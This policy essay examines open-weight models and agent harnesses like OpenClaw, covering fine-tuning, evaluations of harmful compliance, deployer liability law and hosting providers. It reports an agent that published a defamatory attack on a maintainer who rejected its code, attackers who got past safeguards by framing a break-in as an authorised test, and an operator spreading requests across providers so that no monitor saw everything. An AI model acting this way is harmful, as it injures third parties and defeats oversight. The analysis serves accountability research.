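An agent can get around the filter more simply, by looking up what the model wasn't taught. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model with no training on biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or paper. An agent with a browser can look for that paper itself, and if it runs on a private machine, no provider can notice the search. The model's lack of knowledge may still offer a little protection, since human experts search better than beginners and the same could be true of models. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

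Filtering could even make a model easier to misuse in some respects. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that removing dangerous material might leave models "naive" and unable to recognise that somebody is using them for harm. This is plausible because a model that has never read about explosives may not understand why a customer wants a certain combination of chemicals. But he offered no measurements, and a naive model would presumably also give worse advice to someone trying to build a bomb.

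Dangerous knowledge is harder to remove for hacking than for biology, because someone who defends a network needs to know much of what an attacker knows. An agent that uses a shell also needs much of that knowledge for harmless work. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can help with hacking at all.

### Habits of restraint

Hardly anyone seems to have studied whether a model's habits of restraint survive fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues do not discuss asking before acting, and no one appears to have published a test of how often an agent still stops for permission after being fine-tuned. Anthropic's figures on how often Claude Code asks questions don't show the effect of outside fine-tuning, because nobody outside the company can change Claude's weights.

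Judging from the research on filtering, the methods that best survive publication probably do little to limit autonomy, including how long an unattended agent works before asking anyone. Autonomy depends on general skill (planning, using tools, recovering from errors) and on disposition, meaning whether the model tends to carry on or to stop and ask. Filtering works best when a developer can remove an entire field that most users don't need, such as knowledge about pathogens. Removing planning this way would make the model useless as an agent, and the effects of filtering for simple dispositions do not last.

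This inference could be wrong. Toxicity and refusal are different from checking before an irreversible step, which may depend more on general skill. A model that understands a task well should be better at noticing when an instruction is ambiguous. If so, some caution would survive any fine-tuning that keeps the model competent. Someone could test this fairly cheaply by fine-tuning an open-weight agent on ordinary office work and comparing how often it checks with the user before and after the fine-tuning.

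Ordinary fine-tuning seems likely to be a bigger threat to a model's restraint than tampering. Companies that train agents on their own work would naturally use records of successfully completed tasks. If the agent in those records never stops to ask, the new model will probably learn not to ask either. No one would have intended that, and the company might even count it as an improvement.

Deliberate tampering seems less necessary to stop an agent's questions than to stop its refusals. Developers also train models to follow users' instructions, so an owner who finds the questions annoying can usually just tell the agent not to ask. In OpenClaw, one line in a memory file might be enough. But owners also have good reasons to keep some restraint, since few people want an agent that deletes their mail, even if many want one that answers every question.

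### The same model in different harnesses

Even when a model's weights are unchanged, its training may have different effects in different harnesses. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw and five commercial products built on it. Its 205 test cases fall into 13 categories that follow the stages of a computer attack, from exploring a network to stealing or destroying data. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the harmful request.

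Two of their comparisons help separate the model's effect from the harness's. In one, they kept OpenClaw and changed the model from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini to Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5. In the other, they kept Kimi-K2.5 and changed the harness from OpenClaw to KimiClaw, Moonshot's own hosted version. Exfiltration means sending stolen data out of a system, and lateral movement means spreading from one computer to others on the same network. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly how high or low the true rate could be given so few tests.

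| Harness and model | Exfiltration, 15 tests | Lateral movement, 12 tests | All 205 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4-Mini | 0, or 0% (0–22%) | 1, or 8% (0–38%) | 40, or 20% |
| OpenClaw with Kimi-K2.5 | 3, or 20% (4–48%) | 1, or 8% (0–38%) | 50, or 24% |
| KimiClaw with Kimi-K2.5 | 0, or 0% (0–22%) | 8, or 67% (35–90%) | 84, or 41% |

In OpenClaw, GPT-5.4-Mini complied in 0% of the exfiltration tests and Kimi-K2.5 in 20%, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that GPT-5.4-Mini suppresses such requests more strictly. That gap is only three tests. If the two models were equally likely to comply, a difference at least this large would occur in about one comparison in five. Over all 205 tests, Kimi-K2.5 complied ten more times than GPT-5.4-Mini, which could also easily be luck, and GPT-5.4-Mini did worse in four of the 13 categories.

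The evidence that the harness matters is stronger. If the harness made no difference, a gap as large as the overall one, 84 successful attacks against 50, would arise by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. A gap as large as the one in lateral movement would arise about once in a hundred, but this overstates the evidence somewhat, because lateral movement has the widest gap of the 13 categories and the widest of 13 will often look large by chance. These calculations also treat every test as independent, although several tests resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is greater.

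The same model complied with far more harmful requests in KimiClaw than in OpenClaw. Wang and colleagues attribute this to KimiClaw's deeper use of tools, its persistence over many steps and its more permissive settings. They did not change these features one at a time, so they cannot say which mattered. KimiClaw also has a filter that blocks messages with certain sensitive words before they reach the agent. KimiClaw stopped all 15 exfiltration attempts, while the same model in OpenClaw let three through. The filter may have helped by blocking attempts that the model would have let through despite its training.

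The scoring also makes the agents look more dangerous than they are. The successful attacks on KimiClaw include listing which administrator commands the user may run and creating a hidden folder with tight permissions, which system administrators do every day. An agent that refused such requests would be useless for maintaining a server. With more than 1,200 test rounds across six products and 205 cases, there was probably only about one attempt per case on each product, and models don't always respond the same way twice.

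Tencent's QClaw had the highest overall success rate, about 55%. Paired with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, it complied with 12 of the 14 requests to find passwords and other credentials. This shows that an unaltered model from a company that trains for caution may still hand over credentials in somebody else's agent. Claude wasn't tested in plain OpenClaw, so the result doesn't show whether the model or the harness was at fault.

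These tests mainly measure refusals. None measured how often an agent asked the user to confirm before acting, which would have been more informative about autonomy.

### What developers chose to train in

Training can survive publication only if the developer did it, and developers make very different choices about what training to do. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, is a good example because several organisations have tested its refusals. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considered it the open-weight model with the strongest cyber skills at the time of testing.

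The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran the model on its own servers, as a private owner with enough hardware might. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 hacking requests that openly stated a malicious purpose. It usually refused even when the testers added a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around refusals. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it did not refuse at any point, though each task could run for up to 300 turns.

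GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking benchmark.

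CAISI saw GLM-5.2 refuse most of one set of hacking requests, while SaferAI saw no refusals. CAISI's own two results suggest an explanation. The model apparently reacts much more to a stated bad intention than to the nature of the work. Someone who uses it in an agent seldom states a purpose at every step. The agent receives a task, divides it into smaller ones and requests commands that look technical and harmless in isolation. A refusal that depends on the wording of a request is therefore weaker in an agent than in a chat window, even if nobody has changed the weights.

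CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters that their companies run on their servers, but tested GLM-5.2 without any. This comparison is fair for someone choosing between a hosted model and a downloaded one, but less useful for comparing the training itself, because the filters would disappear if an American company published its weights. The same applies to the comparison in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. The paper reports that simple techniques got around the safeguards of GLM-5.2's successor in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never succeeded against "safeguarded Claude models".

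GLM-5.2 did much better at resisting prompt injection through emails, calendar entries and documents. None of the 31 publicly known attacks that CAISI tried took over the agent. Against attacks that an automated system refined for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as closed American ones. This resistance probably matters more to OpenClaw users than the model's refusals, because a default installation has few other barriers between a hostile email and the shell.

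Resistance to prompt injection also has a better chance of surviving, since the owner benefits from a model that is harder for strangers to take over. Someone who removes refusals might still weaken this resistance by accident. CAISI did not test any model without its trained safeguards, so its results don't show whether this happens.

Strict refusals also have drawbacks, and developers who train fewer of them are not always careless. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to fight off an attacker in July 2026 after a commercial frontier model had refused. The company's security staff had a legitimate reason to want a model that would handle attack code. When hosted models refuse such users, open-weight models with weaker safeguards become more attractive to them.

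### How many people keep the original?

The developer's choices affect only users who run the model more or less as published, and there seem to be no public figures for how many do. Altered versions are common. Özcan and colleagues count thousands on Hugging Face whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards. The creator of the software that the Financial Times used says people have made more than 3,500 such models with it and downloaded them 13 million times.

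The figure of 13 million is his own, and it counts downloads rather than users. One person can download a model many times, and automated systems do so constantly. At three million downloads a month, OpenAI's unaltered gpt-oss-120b alone would reach 13 million in little more than four months. Unaltered models are therefore probably still the norm, at least if downloads of both kinds get about the same use.

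Better figures would be hard to obtain. A developer can watermark the weights to identify its model, but common changes such as fine-tuning or shrinking can make current watermarks undetectable. Researchers can also compare two sets of weights to see whether one derives from the other, but Casper and colleagues calculate that mapping all of Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons. Even a complete map would not show which models people have connected to a mailbox and a shell.

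Most OpenClaw users who run a local model probably use the default, Gemma 4, since most people accept what an installer offers. They keep whatever caution Google trained into the model, mostly without knowing it. Trained caution should therefore do more to prevent accidents among people who never thought about it than to stop someone with a harmful plan, who can find an altered version of the model in a few minutes.

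When people rent an open-weight model from an inference host, the host decides which version of the weights to load, whether to shrink it and whether to add filters. A customer who wants the developer's original has to rely on the host to provide it. CAISI avoided such services in its assessment and warned that tests through them could give different results, especially for safeguards.

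## Can the people who run agents be made to answer for them?

After a developer publishes a model's weights, the deployer still decides what an agent may do and can switch it off. It therefore seems natural to make deployers answer for what their agents do, though that works only if somebody can find them and they have something to lose.

### Responsibility where the control is

Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source web publishing system Drupal, argues for this in his 2026 essay *Responsibility follows control*, published on his site dri.es. He points out that people, often in different organisations, choose which data a model can reach, which tools it may use and whether a person must approve its actions. When harm occurs, he would hold responsible whoever controlled the choices that allowed it, even if that is several people.

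For open-weight models, he divides responsibility among four parties. Developers answer for testing and for the decision to release. Distributors such as Hugging Face answer for showing where a file came from and whether it is intact. Product builders, who connect the model to data and tools, answer for permissions and deployment. Users answer for deliberate misuse.

The argument for holding operators responsible is strongest for agents. A model in a coding agent can write a command that deletes a database, but the command runs only if the agent's permissions and the database's own access rules allow it. Whoever sets those permissions has the last chance to prevent the damage and probably knows what the database is worth, while a developer that published the weights a year earlier knows nothing about it. The developer couldn't solve the problem with stricter training either, because sometimes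 the owner wants the data deleted.

Buytaert uses Drupal as a precedent. He doesn't think the project is responsible when people build fraudulent websites with its code, but it does answer for its own decisions, such as when to disclose a security flaw. He would regulate AI roughly as governments regulate driving, where manufacturers certify their cars, drivers pass a test, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. He would let a government block a release only in rare cases that meet a two-part test. He also fears that rules only the largest laboratories can satisfy would mainly protect those laboratories from competitors. He says he is "firmly in the open-weights camp".

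Buytaert's principle is hard to fault, but his list of duties fits a company's product better than an agent at home. The bookshop owner who installs OpenClaw chooses the tools, grants the access and gives the orders, so she is both product builder and user. If she counted only as a user, she would answer for deliberate misuse, but nobody would answer for her carelessness. The principle gives a better result here, because she controlled the permissions and so should answer for them too.

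If responsibility shrinks with control, developers also have an incentive to publish their weights. Publishing would relieve them of much of their responsibility, while a company that keeps its model on its own servers and looks for abuse would remain responsible for whatever it could have caught. Buytaert could reply that the developer controls the release and must answer for it, but that solves the problem only if someone holds developers to account for their releases.

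The comparison with driving is also weak for a more practical reason, because an agent can work under an invented name and its owner may never be identified. A car, by contrast, has a number plate, and a bar has an address and a licence that can be revoked.

### The rejected code

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. People download it about 130 million times a month, according to his first blog post about what happened to him in February 2026. Coding agents had been sending large numbers of poor contributions to projects like his, so matplotlib's maintainers required that any new code involve a person who understood the change.

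An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement through GitHub, where the maintainers manage their code. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that he had found the improvement himself and left it as an exercise for beginners, even though writing it up took longer than making the change would have. He closed the agent's submission because he had meant the exercise for people.

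The agent then published on its blog an article of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh. It had gone through his past contributions and searched the web for personal information. The article accused him of prejudice, speculated that he felt threatened, and presented invented details as fact. Mossdorf's *WTF*, an article for the German site heise, quotes the agent's complaint that its 36% speed gain was unwelcome while Shambaugh's 25% was fine. The agent posted an apology a day later but kept submitting code to other projects. The maintainers eventually decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth adding, whoever wrote it.

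The attack partly worked. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, generally from people who had followed a link to its article and had not read his account.

A second falsehood about Shambaugh appeared on the technology news site Ars Technica, which covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had made up. The site admitted this and retracted the article, and Shambaugh reports that the journalist apologised and took responsibility. He considers this an example of accountability working, because readers knew whom to blame and could press for a correction. But he had nobody to press about the agent MJ Rathbun, and could only ask people who ran OpenClaw agents to check whether it was theirs.

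### What is known and what the operator claimed

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. According to the statement that Shambaugh published, MJ Rathbun was a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told it to find projects, fix bugs and answer comments, and to do nearly all of this through scheduled jobs that it set up and managed itself. It also kept a blog so that the operator could read about its work instead of receiving messages.

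By this account, the operator supervised the agent only through replies five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the complaints began, the operator's only correction was to tell the agent to "act more professional". Read literally, the operator admits in one sentence of the statement to telling the agent what to say, though the context suggests that a "not" is missing.

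The operator said that OpenClaw ran in a sandboxed virtual machine and used its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data from leaking. These precautions are sensible for protecting an owner, but they did nothing to protect Shambaugh, because the agent needed only a GitHub account and a blog to harm him.

The operator also claimed to have switched between models from several providers, so no single company saw everything the agent did. The operator's statement doesn't make clear whether this was the purpose or a side effect. If the claim is true, it shows a weakness in usage monitoring even for hosted models. One provider might have seen research into a programmer's career and another a request to publish a blog post, neither of which looks alarming on its own.

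None of this is verified. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists both the operator and the underlying model as unidentified, so outsiders can't tell whose training failed or whether the weights were public. The case is therefore better evidence about open-source harnesses than about open-weight models.

The public record establishes the rejected request, the attack article and the apology. GitHub's data also show that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the article appeared eight hours into that stretch. This is good evidence that a program did the work, but much weaker evidence that nobody directed it, since the operator could have sent it a message at any time. Willison also noted that an OpenClaw agent might well do this alone, but that its owner could just as easily have prompted it.

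Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. These are the victim's own guesses, but he sets out the evidence for each possibility. He also admits that the operator may have invented the whole statement, including the file that supposedly defined the agent's personality.

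That file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh found no sign of a jailbreak in it. OpenClaw's standard version includes an invitation for the agent to revise the file, and the operator claimed not to know when some of the combative lines had appeared. So the operator, the maintainers who wrote the template and the agent's own edits may all have contributed to the result.

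The operator is still responsible under Buytaert's principle in nearly every account of what happened. The operator could have required approval before anything went online, read the personality file occasionally, or shut the agent down on the first day. An operator who ordered the attack deserves more blame than one who wasn't monitoring the agent, but either one controlled its permissions. Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down and the account became inactive, but the operator has faced no known consequence.

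### An attack on Taiwan's government

MJ Rathbun's operator at least answered a public appeal, but the people behind a break-in at Taiwanese government agencies in July 2026 had strong reasons to stay hidden. In August, the Israeli cybersecurity company Dream reported that it had found the attackers' working files in an online archive, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). The files showed a system built from OpenClaw and Hermes, two free agent programs that were not designed for hacking.

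CNN's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) reports, citing Dream, that up to eight agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 user accounts and took 2,500 personnel records over four days. When one method failed, the system looked for another. The attack also extended to Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

CNN reports that experts believe this was the first known fully autonomous attack on government agencies, but Taiwan's digital ministry said hackers combined manual work with agents such as OpenClaw. Blanchard and Satter (2026), in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, quote the security researcher Cris Thomas, who points out that somebody had to choose the target and set the objective. Dream declined to share its data with Blanchard and Satter, so outsiders cannot easily check how autonomous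 the attack was, and the ministry's account seems safer for now.

The difference hardly matters for responsibility, because in both versions a person chose to attack a government and set the agents to work. The difficulty is identifying and catching that person. The attackers' internal documents were in simplified Chinese, which suggests a link to China, but neither Dream nor Taiwan has named a culprit. If the attackers are in China, a Taiwanese court is unlikely to get hold of them. Breaking into government computers was already a crime, and a new duty for deployers to supervise their agents would not have deterred anyone willing to commit it.

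Dream could not determine which model the agents used. The attackers had got around the model's safeguards by presenting the break-in as an authorised test of the agencies' security. That fits CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 reacted more to a stated bad purpose than to the nature of the work. If the model was hosted, its provider may hold account records that could help investigators, but there is no such provider if the attackers ran downloaded weights on their own machines. In this respect, publishing weights makes it harder to hold deployers responsible, as well as harder for developers to keep control.

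### Careless, hostile, unknown and absent operators

Legal responsibility works best on people who are careless and easy to find. Suppose the bookshop owner's agent forwards the distributor's confidential prices to all her customers. The distributor knows who she is and can claim compensation. After hearing of a few such claims, other shopkeepers might turn on approvals or pay for a product with tighter limits.

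It is less clear what she would have had to do to count as careful. A court might or might not find it reasonable for a shopkeeper to trust OpenClaw's permissive defaults. If she had to pay, she would probably struggle to recover the money from the maintainers, since the MIT licence disclaims liability to users. The people who understand the settings least could therefore bear the cost. Buytaert's principle would also make the maintainers answer for the defaults they chose, but the licence is written to prevent that.

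Liability worries hostile operators only if they expect to be identified, and they can now order an attack and then claim that the agent did it unprompted. Shambaugh's uncertainty, even with days of public activity to study, shows how hard that claim is to disprove. He thinks the distinction matters little to victims, since either way it has become easy to damage someone's reputation. It does matter to a court deciding how severely to punish the operator.

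Unknown operators can sometimes be traced. Shambaugh found clues to the location of MJ Rathbun's operator but kept them to himself because he didn't want a witch hunt. Few victims have his skills, though, and his search was easier because the agent did most of its work in public. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026), there is still no reliable way to trace a harmful agent to the account that deployed it. Participants in a workshop described in IST's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* warned of a "traceability crisis", because current login and record-keeping methods are designed on the assumption that an identifiable person is behind each action. Shambaugh wants rules that tie agents to their owners, and most such schemes would need online services to cooperate.

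Even an operator who is honest, solvent and easy to name is no use while the harm is happening if he has stopped paying attention. A court can award compensation later, but that doesn't stop the agent. MJ Rathbun kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator never explained why. An agent that depends on a hosted model will at least stop when the provider blocks the account or the owner's credit runs out. An agent using a local model on a forgotten computer has neither limit, so it could continue until the machine fails or somebody unplugs it.

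### What the law covers when someone runs an agent at home

The European Union's AI Act places duties on deployers, which Article 3(4) defines as people or bodies that use an AI system under their authority, except in a "personal non-professional activity". The bookshop owner is a deployer when her agent orders stock, but not when the same agent sorts her private mail.

MJ Rathbun's operator, who described the agent as a social experiment, would probably fall outside the definition, at least if the experiment was unrelated to their job. The exclusion depends on the user's purpose, not on how many strangers the agent deals with. That made sense for a person chatting with a model at home, but it makes less sense for an agent that submits code overnight to software used around the world.

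Even a shopkeeper who counts as a deployer has few duties under the Act, because reordering books is not a high-risk use. The Act's main requirements for deployers, including human oversight by competent people, apply to high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants.

Article 2(12) also exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are put on the market or into service as high-risk systems, or fall under Article 5, which bans certain practices, or Article 50, which requires transparency. OpenClaw has the MIT licence, so most home uses appear to qualify. The exemption is less clear for an installation that runs a proprietary model such as Claude, because only part of that system is free software. The Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, and Article 2(12) doesn't determine their obligations.

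The transparency exception could matter for agents that write to people. Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The rule may well apply to an agent that answers strangers' messages, whether or not it is open-source. It wouldn't have helped Shambaugh, who already knew that MJ Rathbun was an AI agent and closed its request for that reason.

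Neither article exempts hobbyists from ordinary national law, so someone in the EU whose agent defames a neighbour or breaks into a computer can still be sued or prosecuted. But the Act doesn't require that person to supervise the agent, keep records of what it did or give its victims a way to reach its owner.

California has taken a different approach with AB 316, which the governor signed in October 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. Under the law's operative section, 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not claim as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section makes no exception for private use, so it covers hobbyists as well as companies. It also covers the developer of an open-weight model and anyone who has fine-tuned it.

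Under this rule, "the agent did it by itself" would be no defence for MJ Rathbun's operator in a Californian civil court, whether or not the operator ordered the attack. The legislators were probably not thinking of agents that people run at home. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a statement from her office, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell cited cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm.

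The change is still modest. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, state law already made people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care in managing their property. AB 316 removes one defense to such a claim, but the plaintiff must still prove the claim. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted", which seems fair.

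Defendants may still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or say that someone else was partly at fault. An operator might say that nobody could have expected a coding agent to attack a stranger over rejected code. Courts will have to distinguish this from the similar argument that the agent acted autonomously. The argument that the harm was unforeseeable would have been fairly persuasive in February 2026, when Shambaugh knew of no earlier case, but it should be less persuasive now, after so much publicity. The operator could also blame the maintainers' template or the model's training, which might bring the developer back into the dispute.

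| Provision | Effect | What it leaves uncovered at home |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(4) | Defines who has a deployer's duties | Anyone who runs an agent for private, non-professional purposes, however many strangers it affects |
| AI Act, Article 2(12) | Exempts most free and open-source systems | Most home uses of a harness like OpenClaw, including the choice of default permissions |
| California's AB 316 | Stops defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy in civil cases | Supervision and record-keeping before any harm, and harm that the operator could not have foreseen |

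AB 316 also doesn't help a victim identify the defendant. In the United States, a victim can usually sue an unnamed person and ask the court to order an online service to reveal who holds an account. This might work against an operator who registered with a real email address or paid a model provider by card. It is less likely to work if the agent runs on downloaded weights and uses accounts opened under a false name, because the services may have no record of the operator's real name.

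## Can online services and hosting companies limit what agents do?

An agent on a private machine still depends on other companies, because somebody has to supply its model and most useful work involves online accounts. The bookshop owner's agent needed Telegram for its instructions, a mailbox for the price list and the distributor's website for the order. These companies can act within minutes and, unlike a court, don't first have to identify the operator. How far they can restrain an agent depends on what they can see and how easily its owner can replace them.

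### Sites that distribute weights

Hugging Face and similar sites can see who uploads a model, what the uploader writes about it and how often people download it, but not what anyone does with it afterwards. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with the code-hosting site GitHub, points out that these sites enforce their rules through user logins. This gives them more power over people who upload models than over people who download them.

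A site can reject a model, take it down, suspend the uploader or hide the model from search results. It could also review each model's documentation and testing before publication, but the workshop's participants saw two problems with this. Developers often revise models many times, and the law or the public might treat a site that approves every upload as a publisher rather than the neutral platform it wants to be.

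Deciding what to reject is also hard. Partnership on AI asked sites to make it harder to find models that someone has altered to do harm. Two years later, Hugging Face still carried thousands of models whose refusals had been removed, so it either doesn't count removing refusals as harm or doesn't enforce its rules. There is a case for tolerating such models, since Hugging Face's own security staff needed a permissive one to fight off the attack in July 2026. A user who can't find a model on one site can still get it from another or from anyone who kept a copy.

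### Companies that run open-weight models

An inference host can see much more than a download site can. It receives every prompt, including any file contents the harness adds, and it produces every command the agent will run. It can filter requests, slow down or ban a customer, or decline to offer a model. Partnership on AI considers a host's powers similar to those of a company that builds its own AI application, and thinks hosts should monitor use and enforce their terms directly.

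How much this matters depends on how many people rent open-weight models rather than running them at home. The 2024 workshop found the split unclear, and nobody seems to have published a reliable figure since. Most users of the largest models probably rent them, because the hardware is expensive.

The best public data come from OpenRouter, which passes requests from a single account to many hosts. It studied 100 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* reports that Chinese open models' share of usage grew from 1.2% in late 2024 to a peak of nearly 30% in 2025, with a weekly average of 13% for the year. Dataconomy reports that agents produce more than half of output tokens on OpenRouter. OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, called Chinese open-weight models "disproportionately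 heavy in agentic flows run by U.S. firms".

These figures cover customers who chose a service designed for switching between models, so open models probably have a smaller share of the whole market. The investor Tunguz, who analysed OpenRouter's data, still calls open models "a fraction of overall inference".

OpenRouter also ranks the models that OpenClaw users choose. The table groups the ten most used by developer, using a monthly ranking in OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* that appears to date from autumn 2026.

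| Developer | Models in the top ten | Tokens in the month | Share of the top ten's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepFun | 1 | 6.29 trillion | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.66 trillion | 23% |
| MiniMax | 2 | 1.38 trillion | 12% |
| Z.ai | 2 | 0.89 trillion | 8% |
| Nvidia | 1 | 0.31 trillion | 3% |

No model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google made the list, but OpenClaw users may still be using them, because the rankings measure only use on OpenRouter (OpenRouter, *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw*, 2026). They leave out requests sent straight to Anthropic or OpenAI through a Claude or ChatGPT login, and requests to a copy of Gemma 4 running on a user's own computer. The rankings also don't separate open-weight models from the rest, and StepFun's leading model is a preview version, which may not be available for download.

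A large amount of OpenClaw's work evidently passes through companies that could monitor it. OpenRouter can tell which requests come from OpenClaw, at least when the harness identifies itself. A host could probably also recognise the half-hourly heartbeat of an unattended agent, and it could periodically ask the customer to confirm that someone is still supervising. But hosts charge by the token, so they earn more from agents that run constantly, and a customer who dislikes one host's rules can easily move to another.

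### Saxe's underground market

The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that customers whom every respectable host would ban may soon have hosts of their own. Before Z.ai released GLM-5.2, he writes, attackers could open fake accounts with a company like Anthropic and talk its model into helping them, but the company kept logs. If someone later discovered the attack, the logs could expose the attackers' methods and targets.

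He argues that GLM-5.2 removes this risk because it can work through long tasks about as well as the best hosted models and runs privately on eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. Smaller versions will need less hardware. He expects criminals to start selling access to such models, along with harnesses made for attacks, much as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. Buyers would need no chips or technical skill, and nobody would refuse their requests.

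Most of this is plausible, since the weights are free and removing a model's refusals is cheap. The weakest part is the assumption that buyers would escape surveillance. The seller could read everything they send and use it to blackmail them, or the police could seize the records. The seller would also need chips, perhaps from a cloud company that checks its customers' identities. Saxe wrote soon after the model's release and gave no example of such a market, so "there is no stopping attackers" was mostly a forecast.

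One of Saxe's readers was surprised that criminals were not already using DeepSeek's V4 models widely. The reader suspected that big models are hard to set up and that renting them from an outside host is risky because of monitoring. If so, ordinary hosts deter some attackers, at least until an underground host becomes easy to find. Saxe would put less effort into keeping the best models from attackers and more into getting them to defenders, even if some attackers also get access.

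### Companies that sell hosted models

A company such as Anthropic or Google sees every request to its hosted model but can't always tell who sent it. Resellers buy subscriptions and pass on other people's requests, so the company sees only the reseller's account. According to *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude*, Anthropic's usage policy from 12 November 2026 forbids this and bars businesses that build Claude into their services from misrepresenting who their end users are. These rules protect Anthropic's revenue as well as its ability to identify abusers.

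In February 2026, Google became the next large company after Anthropic to act against OpenClaw. It cut off customers who had connected the harness to Antigravity, its coding platform, to use Gemini models under a subscription. VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage cutting off OpenClaw users* quotes the Google engineer Varun Mohan, who blamed a "massive increase in malicious usage" for poor service to everyone else. By "malicious" he seems to have meant heavy use that broke the terms, because he added that some of these customers hadn't known about the rule and would be given a way to regain access. A customer's post on Google's forum, *[Urgent] Mass 403 ToS Bans on Gemini API/Antigravity*, quotes a clause against using the service "in connection with products not provided by us". Steinberger announced in response that OpenClaw would drop support for Google.

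Anthropic's restrictions were less final than they looked in April. Later that month, KOCPC reports, OpenClaw's documentation stated that Anthropic's staff had "allowed again" one way of using a Claude subscription, in which OpenClaw runs Anthropic's own command-line program in the background and the user signs in there. On 15 June, when Anthropic paused its separate credit meter, its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) confirmed that outside apps still drew on the ordinary subscription limits. In October the company added monthly API credits to three of its plans.

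Junaid (2026), in *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps*, however, complained in July that when he used Pi, another open-source harness, Anthropic charged him by the token on top of his subscription. This may be because Pi has its own Claude login. Under Anthropic's *Legal and compliance*, other developers may not offer one, but users may sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code. Anthropic also reserves the right to enforce these terms without notice, so people who build an overnight agent on a subscription can't be sure it will keep working.

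### Safety, cost or competition?

Google and Anthropic acted mostly because of cost. Both said that outside harnesses were overloading their systems. Axios quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that its subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, an analyst calculated that his assistant would cost him $25 to $50 a day after the April change. The Next Web (2026) reported cost increases of up to 50 times for some users.

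Safety seems to have played little part, since Anthropic let anyone who paid more continue as before. The arrangement it later accepted also lets Anthropic measure how much an OpenClaw user consumes, but OpenClaw still decides whether the agent needs approval before running a command.

Competition is harder to rule out as a motive. Google acted about a week after OpenAI announced that it had hired Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, and VentureBeat argues that this cut off a tool with ties to OpenAI from Google's best models. But OpenClaw was growing very quickly in those weeks, so Google would probably have had an overload problem whoever employed him. Anthropic openly gave priority to customers of its own products and its API, which helps Claude Code against other harnesses. According to Axios, OpenAI used Anthropic's limits to attract heavy users to Codex. It seems likely that cost made the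 companies act and that rivalry made them less reluctant.

There is also a safety argument for such restrictions, though neither company appears to have used it. A limit that a company builds into its own harness doesn't apply when the model runs in another one. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* (2026) found that the new rule against recreating video games seemed to apply only when people used Claude Code with Opus 5.5. The same model in a different harness would probably still build the game. A company might use the same kind of instruction against a more serious risk, such as by making an agent ask before it deletes a database.

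A limit on the company's servers is much harder to avoid. Anthropic gives only approved organisations access to its models' full hacking abilities, and an organisation it has turned down presumably can't get that access by changing the harness.

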